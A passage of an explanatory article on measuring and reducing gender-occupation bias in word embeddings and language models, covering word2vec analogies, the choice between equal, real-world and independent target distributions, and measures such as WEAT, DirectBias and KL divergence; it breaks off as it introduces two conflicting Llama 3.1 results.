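# Debiasing word embeddings and fine-tuning language models toward a chosen social distribution

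## Word vectors, language models and the gender associations they learn

In natural language processing, debiasing means changing the proportions in which a model trained on text links social groups with roles. A model that learned from news articles will typically link *nurse* more closely with women and *architect* more closely with men. Anyone who wants different proportions has to choose them (the target distribution), measure how far the model is from them, alter the model and check the result. Researchers have worked mostly on gender and occupation, where they can compare a model with official statistics on who holds which job.

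The work covers two kinds of model. A word embedding holds one fixed list of numbers for each word. A language model assigns probabilities to words in context, and today's chatbots are language models. Researchers first described the gender problem in detail in embeddings, which are older and much simpler.

### How word2vec learns from neighbouring words

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that stands for a word, learned so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the best-known method of learning these lists, later called word2vec. One version predicts a word from the four words before it and the four after it. The other, skip-gram, predicts the words around a given word, up to ten places away in the paper's experiments.

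Take skip-gram and the sentence "The nurse checked her notes". The program looks up the current vector for *nurse* and computes from it a probability that each word in the vocabulary occurs nearby. For a candidate neighbour *o* and a starting word *w*, that probability is

p(o | w) = exp(v′ₒ · v_w) / Σ exp(v′ · v_w),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The dot stands for multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results, and v′ is a second vector that each word has for its role as a neighbour. Since *her* did occur near *nurse*, training shifts both vectors slightly so that this probability rises. The sum is slow to compute for a large vocabulary, so Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, offered a cheaper exercise in which the program learns to tell real neighbours from a handful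 of words drawn at random.

Once a model has trained on billions of words, each word's vector summarises the words that tend to appear near it. Two words with similar neighbours get similar vectors, even if they never appear in the same sentence. Nobody labels the training text. Mikolov and colleagues plotted the vectors for countries and their capitals and found that the pairs lined up in a regular pattern, although they had given the program no information about what a capital is.

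The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is the cosine of the angle between the vectors: 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

### King, queen, programmer, homemaker

Differences between vectors are also informative. To solve "man is to king as woman is to x", the program takes the vector for *king*, subtracts the vector for *man* and adds the vector for *woman*. It then returns *queen*, the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result when the three words in the question are excluded.

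In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) applied the same arithmetic to a public word2vec embedding trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word. When they replaced *king* with *computer programmer*, the answer was *homemaker*. The same method completed "father is to doctor as mother is to" with *nurse*. They also generated 150 pairs of words that differed in roughly the way *she* differs from *he*, and showed each pair to ten American crowd workers. At least five of the ten saw a gender stereotype in 29 pairs, including nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry, and at least five judged the gender difference appropriate in 72 pairs, such as queen–king.

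No one programmed these patterns in, and there is now a reasonable account of how they arise. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, model each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not royal, feminine or masculine. Each attribute makes certain neighbours more or less likely, independently of the others. In this model, switching a word from masculine to feminine multiplies the chance of any given neighbour by the same factor, whether the word is *king* or *man*. Methods like word2vec in effect work with logarithms of these chances, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The switch therefore becomes a fixed step that can be added to any vector, which is why the king–queen sum works.

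The model also explains the earlier observation that the arithmetic still works after all co-occurrences of the paired words, such as *king* with *queen*, are deleted from the corpus. The pattern is spread over all their other neighbours. An occupation can therefore pick up a feminine component without ever appearing next to *woman*, if it often appears near the same words as *woman*. The training procedure cannot distinguish *queen*, which is feminine by definition, from *nurse*, which is feminine only because the nurses in the articles are mostly women. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends this kind of explanation to language models.

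The *homemaker* result is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the standard code cannot return a word from the question, so "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" is an impossible answer. When they lifted the restriction, the programmer query returned *computer_programmer* and the doctor query returned *doctor*. But the standard analogies also depend on the restriction. Without it, "man is to king as woman is to what?" usually returns *king*, and accuracy on the standard analogy test falls from 74% to 21%. This happens because the vector arithmetic ends close to where it started, and the code returns the nearest word it is allowed to. Nissim and colleagues did not doubt that embeddings encode human biases, but they objected to using analogies to measure them. Later association tests compare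 the similarities between word vectors directly.

### How a language model differs

Word2vec gives *nurse* the same vector in every sentence. A language model takes a passage and gives a probability for each word that could fill a given position. Masked models, such as BERT, fill in a blank using the words on both sides of it. Autoregressive models, such as GPT-2 and the chatbots that came after it, work from left to right. They give a probability for each possible next word based on everything so far, add a word, and repeat. Researchers therefore have to test the two designs differently. To find out which actions models associate with people, Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, gave BERT a sentence with a gap, "The person is ___", and had GPT-2 continue from "The person is".

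A language model assigns probabilities to words, and these can be converted directly into shares. Suppose that after "The nurse picked up" a model gives *her* a probability of 0.45 and *his* 0.05. The split between those two words is 90 to 10, which can be compared with a target. An embedding provides only distances, and someone has to decide how to convert a distance into a share.

A language model's association of nurses with women can override context, such as a pronoun that points to a man. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs (2026)* describes continuations of the opening "At the altar, the nurse and his partner". In nine of them, an automatic reading of the story still identified the nurse as a woman. In one of these, the man at the altar is a former appendicitis patient, and "she'd been his nurse during the recovery". These nine stories do not establish how often this happens.

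### Fine-tuning, LoRA and KL divergence

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a narrower objective. Usually, the developer collects examples of a context and a desired continuation, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers it computes with) to make those continuations more likely. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each variant requires a complete new copy of the model. For GPT-3, a large model from 2020, each copy had 175 billion weights.

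Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a now common way to fine-tune a model by training far fewer values. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. Training changes only B and A. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries. With a rank of 4, meaning that B has four columns and A four rows, B and A together have 98,304 entries. Because Hu and colleagues also applied this to only some of the matrices, the part of GPT-3 that they had to store for each variant shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The results were as good as those of full fine-tuning, or better, on the tasks they tried. Subtracting BA restores the original model.

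To steer a model toward a target, a developer needs a number for how far away it is. The common choice is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. For a target P and a model's distribution Q,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)).

If the target is an even split between *she* and *he* and the model gives 90 to 10, the KL divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. At 60 to 40 it is about 0.02. Swapping the distributions, so that the model's 90 to 10 is P and the even split is Q, changes the first figure to 0.37, so a reported KL value means little without its direction.

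### Why text is not a census

It would be convenient if the training text recorded who does what in the right proportions. It doesn't, for at least two reasons.

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted words in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. *Murdered* appeared 2.8 million times, *breathed* 725,000 times and *hugged* 610,000 times. People leave out what their readers already assume and mention exceptions, such as "a man with one leg" or "a blue pencil".

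In the embedding, *nurse* lies closer to *female* than to *male*, even though Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse". They also note that "female quarterback" far outnumbers "male quarterback". Counting such phrases alone would suggest that nursing is a man's job, but word2vec learns from all the words around *nurse* across the corpus, and the occasional "male" before it is a small part of them.

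Whether language models correct for reporting bias or make it worse seems to depend on the model and the subject. Shwartz and Choi compared estimates of how often people perform various actions with figures based on US statistics. Raw text counts had a KL divergence of 2.94 from the real frequencies, RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77 each. The models diverged more than the text did, largely because they overstated rare events such as dying. Researchers call it bias amplification when a model's output is more skewed than the data or the world it reflects. Two years later, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases? (2022)* tested whether models could name an object's typical colour. Text counts can mislead here, since "green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google Books. Small models did no better than such counts, but large ones did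 far better. Both results are old by the standards of the field and neither concerns gender, so they are a poor basis for predicting which gender a current model will associate with nurses.

The other reason is age. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, used nine embeddings, each trained on American text from a single decade between 1910 and 1990. For every occupation, they measured how much closer its vector was to words for women, such as *she* and *female*, than to words for men. They then compared this difference with the percentage of women in the occupation according to the US census.

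Occupations as a whole leaned toward men in the embeddings, and that lean shrank steadily from the 1950s to the 1990s as women's share of the jobs grew. A given lean corresponded to about the same percentage of women whichever decade the text came from. An embedding of 1950s text therefore roughly reproduces the workforce of the 1950s. This is the historical distribution, meaning each group's share of a role as the training text presents it. The real-world distribution is each group's share of a role in official statistics for a stated place and year. A model trained on text accumulated over decades doesn't correspond to any particular year.

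The match with the census was loose even within a period. In the Google News embedding, women's share of each occupation in 2015 accounted for about half of the variation in lean (r² = 0.499), and in some single decades it accounted for much less. In every decade, occupations with equal numbers of women and men were still closer to the words for men. Stereotypes seem to explain part of the remaining variation. In a 2017 preprint of the study, Garg and colleagues compared the Google News embedding with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation is. The ratings accounted for 66% of the variation and actual job shares for 41%, and once the ratings were included, the job shares added nothing significant. This suggests that retraining on recent text would bring a model's associations closer to the present but not make them match the census.

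## Choosing the target: equal shares, real-world shares or no association

Neither the training text nor a model trained on it matches the census, so leaving a model alone does not make it neutral. Someone has to decide which proportions it should express. In *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025) define bias as deviation from a desired distribution, which may be an even split or the shares in official statistics, depending on the application. Their bias score for a model is the KL divergence between the desired shares and the model's shares, averaged over all occupations.

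The definition covers two uses of "bias" that otherwise conflict. According to Shrestha and Srinivasan, computer scientists usually call any departure from an even split between women and men a bias, even when the model's shares match the workforce, whereas psychologists would call such a model accurate.

### One occupation, three targets

In the United States, women make up about 21% of software developers and about 92% of dental assistants, according to the 2024 labour statistics that Shrestha and Srinivasan used. Suppose a language model writes a hundred short stories about a software developer and a hundred about a dental assistant, with no hint of the character's gender in the request.

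If the target is the real-world distribution, about 21 of the developers and 92 of the dental assistants should be women. If the target is equal shares, 50 of each should be. The remaining candidate is independence, meaning that the occupation carries no information about gender at all:

P(woman | occupation) = P(woman).

Independence means that women's share of every occupation equals their share of all the people the model describes. If that overall share is 50%, independence and equal shares are the same target. If it is 40%, independence requires women to be 40% of the developers and 40% of the dental assistants. Demographic parity, which requires a system to give an outcome at the same rate to every group, is equivalent to independence here. If the model makes female and male characters software developers at the same rate, women's share of the developers must equal their share of all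 the characters.

| Target | Women among software developers | Women among dental assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% |
| Official US shares | about 21% | about 92% |
| Independence | women's share of all people described | women's share of all people described |

In a word embedding, independence is a geometric property. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted gender-neutral words such as *nurse* to be equally distant from *he* and *she*.

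Whether a model scores well or badly can depend on the choice of target. A model that splits every occupation 50–50 has zero KL divergence from the equal target, but its divergence from the official shares is 0.18 for software developers and 0.41 for dental assistants. A model that matched the official shares exactly would have zero divergence from them, but its divergence from the equal target would be 0.21 and 0.61 for the same two occupations.

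Shrestha and Srinivasan found something similar when they scored existing models before any fine-tuning. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, scored 0.0004 against equal shares and 0.123 against US shares (these scores are half the usual KL divergence). Larger Llama models and the Chinese Qwen models showed the same pattern. The near-zero score may make the models look closer to equal shares than they are, because Shrestha and Srinivasan inferred the shares from how well each model predicted whole sentences, and the gendered word is only one part of each sentence.

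The base version of the older BERT was closer to an even split (0.046) than to the official shares (0.270) in mostly male occupations, but closer to the official shares (0.040) than to an even split (0.164) in mostly female ones. The BERT scores were also adjusted by dividing out the model's general preference for male or female words. An even split in these scores therefore means that the occupation makes no difference, which is independence rather than equal shares.

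### The case for neutrality

Bolukbasi and colleagues argued for neutrality with an imagined web search for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory had 127 student pages that differed only in the names. Word vectors could improve the search by relating "graduate research assistant" to "PhD student". But the same vectors place computing terms closer to male names, so if two pages differed only in the names John and Mary, the search engine would rank John's higher. This would make women harder to find as computer scientists and widen an existing gap.

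The argument is convincing for systems that rank or select individuals. If a woman's page shows that she is a software developer, the fact that women make up 21% of software developers is no reason to rank her lower. The argument is weaker when a model invents a developer for a story, because no real person is passed over.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also considered the objection that embeddings merely reflect society, so people should debias society instead. They replied that computer systems increasingly rely on embeddings, and that less biased ones might help reduce bias in society "in a small way". At the very least, they wrote, machine learning should not amplify stereotypes by accident. They conceded that the link between *he* and *computer programmer* might be a useful statistic in some applications, but recommended that developers "err on the side of neutrality" because they thought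 the risk of amplification outweighed the benefit.

That advice leaves open which words should be neutral. *Queen* should stay closer to *she* than to *he*, so someone has to list the words that are gendered by definition, and Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledged that their list was subjective. *Book review*, a post on the Bayesian Investor blog about Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, raises the case of *rabbi*. Whether the word implies a man depends on whether the speaker has Orthodox or Reform Judaism in mind. The reviewer also mentions a debiased system that treated "grandmothered in" as equally appropriate to "grandfathered in", the usual phrase for someone still covered by an old rule. The reviewer thought this looked more like choosing which viewpoint to favour than like being neutral.

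### The case for official figures

Shrestha and Srinivasan defend real-world shares mainly on grounds of accuracy. They argue that a model that misrepresents the world is likely to mislead its users and is less useful for checking facts. They add that equal shares are undesirable in some medical uses, such as health chatbots, because biological predispositions differ with age and sex.

The medical example does not carry over easily to jobs. If a disease is more common in women, a patient's sex is evidence about what is wrong with her. Knowing that most dental assistants are women doesn't help anyone in the same way, and Shrestha and Srinivasan tested only occupations. They also qualify their own proposal, writing that official figures often reflect systemic inequality, so developers should justify using them case by case and not use them to excuse unfair outcomes.

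Another argument for official shares is that people seem to expect them. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked American crowd workers to estimate the percentage of women in each occupation. The estimates tracked the official figures well (R² = 0.72). In another study, they showed people eight search results for an occupation, with the mix of women and men altered, and asked how well the images matched the search term. People gave higher ratings when the majority gender in the images was also the majority in the occupation.

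Kay and colleagues therefore expected that correcting image results to match the official shares would hardly affect how good the results seemed to users. They thought an even balance would probably lower perceived quality at first, though the loss might fade as people's expectations changed. They did not favor either design.

*[Book Review] “The Alignment Problem” by Brian Christian*, a post funded by the forum LessWrong, makes the accuracy argument more bluntly. The reviewer points out that most nurses are women and argues that people will call a language sexist if it reflects this, but that if it doesn't, "your map deviates from the territory". On this view, removing the association makes the model worse at describing the world.

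The objection has merit, but it doesn't support leaving a model as it is. Associations learned from text match the census only loosely, so anyone who wants a model to reflect the real world accurately should also favor editing it, to bring it closer to official statistics.

The objection also conflates knowing a statistic with acting on it. A model can answer "about 92%" when someone asks how many US dental assistants are women, and still make half of the dental assistants in its stories men. Readers don't normally take a single story as a claim about the workforce. They may well take the output that way if they ask for a picture of a typical dental practice or for a thousand invented survey respondents, and then the map objection fully applies. It also applies to depictions of history, as the 2024 dispute over Google Gemini's historical images showed.

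*De-biasing language*, an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, argues instead that fairness concerns the future, while data can only describe the past. That is a reason not to treat last year's figures as an ideal, but it doesn't establish what the ideal is. Someone could aim for a society in which women and men choose freely and still enter some jobs in different numbers. The essay is also sceptical about how much editing can achieve. It argues that the lasting way to change the associations is to hire people without relying on stereotypes, and that the language will then change too.

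Another reply, which can be tested, is that if people learn from model outputs, those outputs can change real-world shares. For example, a model that mostly depicts male developers may discourage women from becoming developers or make employers less likely to hire them.

### Do depicted ratios change beliefs or choices?

The best-known evidence comes from image search. Kay and colleagues collected the top 100 Google images for each of 45 occupations in July 2013 and compared them with US labour statistics. The results slightly exaggerated stereotypes and slightly underrepresented women. In an occupation with equal numbers of women and men, about 45% of the people pictured would be women. The gap was much larger for some occupations. Langston (2015) reported that women made up 11% of the images for *CEO* but 27% of US chief executives.

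To test whether such ratios matter, Kay and colleagues asked participants to estimate the percentage of women in various occupations. Two weeks later, they showed the same participants search results with manipulated ratios and asked again. The earlier estimates predicted the new ones much more strongly (coefficient 0.803) than the percentage of women in the images did (coefficient 0.070, standard error 0.024).

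The effect is therefore real but small. Switching from images of only men to images of only women would raise the average estimate by about 7 percentage points. For software developers, increasing the share of women in the results from 21% to 50% would raise it by about 2 points. Participants gave their new estimates immediately after seeing the images, so the experiment doesn't show how long the change lasted. Kay and colleagues suggested that years of exposure might have a larger effect, as some theories of television's influence predict, but they did not test this.

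Effects were much larger when people knew nothing about the job. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, showed 130 US participants a set of images for each of four occupations that most Americans have never heard of: chandler, draper, lapidary and peruker (a wig maker). In some sets 90% of the people were men, and in others half were. They based these ratios on their Google Images searches for the local word for "person" in 52 countries, which returned about 90% men in Hungary and Turkey and about 50% in Iceland and Finland. The share of men tended to be higher in countries with more gender inequality.

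Before seeing the images, participants mostly thought that a person in any of these jobs was more likely to be a man. Afterwards, 31% of answers named a woman as more likely when the images had been 90% male, and 58% did when the images had been balanced. When participants then chose between a male and a female applicant for a job in each occupation, they picked the woman about 25 percentage points more often after the balanced images (95% confidence interval 16 to 33 points).

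When the images showed equal numbers of women and men, they picked the woman significantly more than half the time. In a further experiment with 137 people, sets of images that were 70% female shifted expectations toward women, and sets that were 90% male shifted them toward men. Hiring choices shifted the same way in another experiment with 128 people.

Perukers are a convenient subject for an experiment because few people have an opinion about them. This also limits what the result implies for nurses or software developers, about whom people have had years to form an impression. Choosing between two photographs in an online study is also very different from hiring someone.

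Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, returned to more familiar occupations and compared images with text, the more relevant of the two for language models. In a preregistered experiment with 423 Americans, participants in one group each searched Google for images of 22 occupations. Those in a second group searched for descriptions of 22 occupations in news articles, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated the gender they associated with an occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

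Associations were 0.06 stronger in the image group than in either of the other groups, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible). For example, participants who had looked up text rated *model* at −0.32, and those who had looked up images rated it at −0.62. The text and control groups differed by only 0.001.

The experiment suggests that text matters less than pictures, though not that gendered text has no effect. One reason is that a sentence about a doctor can leave out the doctor's gender and a photograph usually can't, so the news descriptions that participants found were much less gendered than the images. Participants who did find a gendered description still reported weaker associations (0.35) than those who found a gendered image of the same occupation (0.41).

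Participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly they pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group showed more implicit bias than the control group, but its difference from the text group was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Guilbeault and colleagues called the implicit results only suggestive, partly because psychologists disagree about the test's reliability.

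None of these experiments involved a chatbot, so applying them to language models takes some guesswork. Still, they make it plausible that the proportions in a model's output influence what people believe, particularly about jobs they don't know. That is a good reason to avoid proportions more skewed than reality, which image search has tended to produce. Guilbeault and colleagues found that the average occupation was about 54% male in 2019 US figures and about 57% male in Google's images.

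The experiments are a weaker reason to prefer equal shares to official ones. If balanced depictions do shift beliefs about software developers, people's estimates move away from the true figure of 21%. Whether that is acceptable may depend on whether the aim is to get more girls to consider programming or to show the public how unequal the profession is. According to *Who's a CEO?* (2015), a University of Washington press release about the image search study, Munson mainly hoped that designers would become aware of the consequences and choose deliberately.

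### Friedler's two assumptions about data

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what data record. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) set out these assumptions for automated decisions in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, using college admissions as their main example. Their construct space contains what a college would like to know about applicants, such as their potential. The observed space contains what the college can observe, such as test scores and grades, and the decision space contains the decisions to admit or reject. Each space has a measure of how far apart any two people are.

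One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the data show people roughly as they are. Formally, some mapping from the construct space to the observed space changes the distance between any two people by no more than a small amount ε, so two applicants with similar potential will have similar scores.

The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that groups such as women and men have nearly the same distribution in the construct space. Formally, the Wasserstein distance between any two groups must be less than ε. This distance is roughly how far, on average, one would have to move the members of one group to make their distribution match the other's. Under this assumption, if the groups' test scores differ, the difference must come from how the college observes them, for instance from exam questions that favour one culture. Friedler and colleagues call it structural bias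 when observation distorts the differences between groups more than the differences within them.

People may hold the second assumption because they believe that the groups really are alike. Or they may think that the groups differ for reasons outside anyone's control, such as the quality of the local school, and that a decision should treat them as if they were alike. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but evidence about actual differences is relevant only to the belief that the groups are alike.

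Each assumption justifies a different procedure. If the data show people as they are, a college can be fair by giving similar decisions to applicants with similar data. Forcing equal admission rates on groups would then be unfair, since similar applicants could get different decisions because of their group. If the groups are alike but the data distort them, the college avoids discrimination by giving every group about the same distribution of outcomes, as demographic parity requires. Treating applicants with similar data alike would then carry the distortion into the decisions. Nobody can tell from the data alone which assumption holds, because the data do not show the construct space directly.

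Friedler and colleagues' scheme for decisions about people can also be applied to text. Comparisons between embeddings and the census are strong evidence against the view that the training text shows the world as it is, but someone who holds that view has no reason to change the model. Someone who distrusts the text but trusts official statistics will choose the real-world distribution. Someone who thinks the statistics themselves record the effects of unequal treatment will want women and men to have the same chance of appearing in each occupation. This target is independence, and it gives equal shares if the model describes equal numbers of women and men.

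The choice of target depends largely on what the output is supposed to represent. Official statistics measure fairly directly who works as a dental assistant in the United States today, so "what you see is what you get" is a reasonable assumption for that question. But a figure of 92% women is poor evidence of who could do the job well, or who would choose it without social pressure. Two people can agree on every statistic and still choose different targets because they are asking different questions. The scheme shows that disagreement but cannot settle it, and it gives no reason to use the same target for every request.

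### Which real world?

A developer who chooses official shares must also choose which country's to use. The 21% and 92% are American figures, but a chatbot answers people in many countries. Shrestha and Srinivasan used only US statistics and warned that this could entrench one country's perspective. A worldwide average would not describe any country's actual workforce. A developer could use a different target for each country, but would then need comparable statistics for all of them and a way to tell which country a request concerns.

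A real-world target also depends on the year of its data. Shrestha and Srinivasan used figures for 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues for 2019, and Kay and colleagues for 2012. Women's shares of occupations keep changing, so a real-world target will gradually become inaccurate unless it is updated.

The choice of job categories is less obvious, but it shapes the target just as much. Government categories often don't correspond to ordinary words. Kay and colleagues discarded groupings such as "Musicians, singers, and related workers", which have no single search term, and jobs with gendered names, such as tailor and seamstress. This left 96 of the 535 official occupations. They then removed more because of problems with the images, including *hairdresser*, because most of the pictures also showed a client. The final 45 had about the same spread of gender shares as the full list, so in this case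 the filtering did little to distort the overall distribution.

Shrestha and Srinivasan kept occupations with at least 50,000 workers and shortened their titles to words a model would probably recognize. "Railroad conductors and yardmasters" became *conductor*, which a model may associate with orchestras, in which case the railway figure would be the wrong target. They also left out occupations in which women hold 30% to 45% or 55% to 70% of the jobs, to get clearly male, clearly female and balanced groups. The resulting 225 occupations are useful for testing a method but do not represent the labour market as a whole.

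The US figures that all these researchers used count only women and men. Shrestha and Srinivasan therefore restricted their analysis to those two categories, and named the inclusion of nonbinary people as work still to do. In a study of images, Guilbeault and colleagues let the people who labelled faces answer "non-binary", but left those answers, 2% of the total, out of the main analysis. Anyone who wants a model to represent some software developers as nonbinary will have to find another source for the share or pick a number.

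## Measuring how far a model is from the target

Researchers measure how far a word embedding is from its target by comparing its vectors. With a language model, they can look at the probabilities it assigns to sentences, or give it the same prompt many times and count the answers. The choice of measure matters because the same model can look almost perfectly balanced on one and strongly skewed on another.

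### Association tests for word vectors

The best-known test for embeddings adapts the implicit association test, which relies on people's reaction times. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced the reaction times with cosine similarities. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs four lists of words. In one version, X is a list of eight male names, Y is eight female names, A is career words such as *executive* and *salary*, and B is family words such as *home* and *wedding*. Each name w gets a score,

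s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B,

which is positive if the name is closer to the career words. The effect size compares the two lists of names:

d = (mean score over X − mean score over Y) / standard deviation of the scores over X and Y together.

Suppose John scores 0.10, Paul 0.06, Amy −0.04 and Lisa −0.08. The men average 0.08 and the women −0.06, a gap of 0.14. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.073, gives a d of about 1.9. The largest possible d is 2 when the lists are equally long.

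With the full lists, Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81 in an embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text with GloVe, a method similar to word2vec. To check whether this was luck, they considered other ways of dividing the sixteen names into two groups of eight, and fewer than one in a thousand produced a larger gap. The original psychological study found an effect size of 0.72 in people, but Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures because the "subjects" of their test are words.

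WEAT detects associations well but is poor at measuring how far they are from a target. Its effect size, d, is a ratio, so halving every name's score leaves it unchanged, and a developer who halved the association would see no progress. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also advises caution with WEAT results, citing a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

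Caliskan and colleagues used a related score to compare the embedding with the labour market. For each of 50 occupations, they measured how much closer its vector was to words such as *woman* and *she* than to words such as *man* and *he*. They divided the difference by the spread of the occupation's similarities to all these words. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015 US statistics.

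A correlation of 0.90 means the percentages account for about 81% of the variation in the scores, whereas Garg and colleagues found that they accounted for half in the Google News embedding. The selection of occupations may explain part of the difference. GloVe had no vectors for phrases, so Caliskan and colleagues shortened job titles to single words, turning *chemical engineer* into *engineer*, and dropped occupations where this was impossible.

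The correlation of 0.90 shows that the embedding puts occupations in roughly the right order, from mostly male to mostly female. Even a perfect correlation would not mean that the embedding matched the workforce, because the correlation would stay the same if every occupation moved the same distance toward the male words. A cosine similarity is also not a percentage, so the result doesn't show that the embedding represents software developers as 21% women.

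### DirectBias

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids the conversion to percentages by assuming a target of no association. It uses the gender direction g, the line in the vector space along which pairs such as *she* and *he* differ most. For a list N of words that ought to be neutral,

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ,

where |N| is the number of words in the list and the exponent c sets how strict the measure is. Take three occupations whose cosines with g are 0.20, −0.10 and 0. With c = 1, DirectBias is their average size, 0.10. With c = 0, any gender component at all counts as 1, so the result is two thirds. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest the strict version for uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable.

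DirectBias with c = 1 was 0.08 for 327 occupations in the Google News embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. The figure is less striking given that random vectors in a 300-dimensional space would average about 0.05. Real word vectors are not random, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an average over hundreds of occupations poorly describes a problem concentrated in words like *nurse* and *homemaker*.

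DirectBias also ignores whether a word leans toward men or women, and it cannot measure how far an embedding is from official workforce shares. An embedding in which "dental assistant" leans heavily toward women scores worse than a neutral one, even if the developer wants the embedding to reflect a workforce that is 92% female.

Gender can also affect how close two supposedly neutral words are. *Receptionist* is closer to *softball* than to *football*, probably because *receptionist* and *softball* both have female associations. To estimate how much of the similarity comes from gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender component from both vectors, rescaled them to their original length and measured how much the similarity fell. It fell by 67% for *receptionist* and *softball* but hardly changed for *pitcher* and *softball*, which are obviously connected through the game itself.

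### Scoring template sentences with KL divergence

Researchers can test a language model by putting words from an association test into simple template sentences. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) did this with words from WEAT, using templates such as "T likes A", where T is a word such as *she* or *men* and A is a word from a topic such as mathematics or the arts. It calculated the score from the model's log probabilities.

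Shrestha and Srinivasan turned template scores into shares. They filled sentences such as "My ___ works as a ___" with an occupation and one of 11 pairs of gendered words, such as *sister* and *brother*. For the chat models, they computed the loss L of each complete sentence. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the text, so a likely sentence has a low loss. The model's share of women in an occupation is then

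share of women = Σ exp(−L) over female sentences / Σ exp(−L) over all sentences.

The last step is to compare this share with the target using KL divergence. A model that gives dental assistants 50% men and 50% women has, as before, a divergence of zero from equal shares. Its divergence from the official US shares, 92% women and 8% men, is

0.92 log(0.92/0.5) + 0.08 log(0.08/0.5) ≈ 0.56 − 0.15 = 0.41 nats,

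a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Shrestha and Srinivasan's scores are half the usual size because they take the mean of the two terms instead of their sum, which gives 0.21 for the same model.

KL divergence is larger when a model understates a small group's share than when it overstates that share by the same amount. The official share of women among software developers is 21%. A model that puts it at 8% has a divergence of 0.08, while a model that puts it at 34% has a divergence of 0.04, although both are wrong by 13 percentage points. A model that never describes a female developer has an infinite divergence. This asymmetry is useful if the main worry is that a small group will disappear from the output, but it also means one extreme occupation can dominate an average across occupations.

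### Counting the answers to repeated requests

Template scores depend on sentences that the researcher wrote. Sampling tests the text that the model itself produces. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, asked models about each occupation 100 times, using paraphrases of "What is the gender of the [occupation]?", and counted the answers. Their score for an occupation is the mean absolute error,

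MAE = (1/k) Σ |observed share − target share|,

where k is the number of groups. If 50 of 100 answers about dental assistants are "male", the error is zero against equal shares. Against the US shares it is (|0.50 − 0.92| + |0.50 − 0.08|) / 2 = 0.42. With two groups the terms are always equal, so the error is simply the gap in women's share, here 42 percentage points.

This makes the score easy to read, but even a perfectly balanced model will rarely split 100 answers exactly 50–50. Chance alone produces an average error of about 4 percentage points, so a model with an error of 0.04 against equal shares may be perfectly balanced.

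Like DirectBias, the error has no sign, so Jiang and colleagues also looked at individual occupations. They found that before any retraining, models tended to exaggerate the real skew. For example, women made up 8% of the answers about software developers, compared with 21% of software developers in the US workforce.

Longer texts need an extra step. When Jiang and colleagues requested short stories about a day in the life of someone in each occupation, they used another language model, Qwen3-30B, to classify the character's gender. The story scores therefore include any errors in that classification.

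### Two contradictory results for Llama 3.1

Shrestha and Srinivasan tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta released in 2024, before retraining it toward their targets. Jiang and colleagues did the same, and the two sets of results are hard to reconcile.

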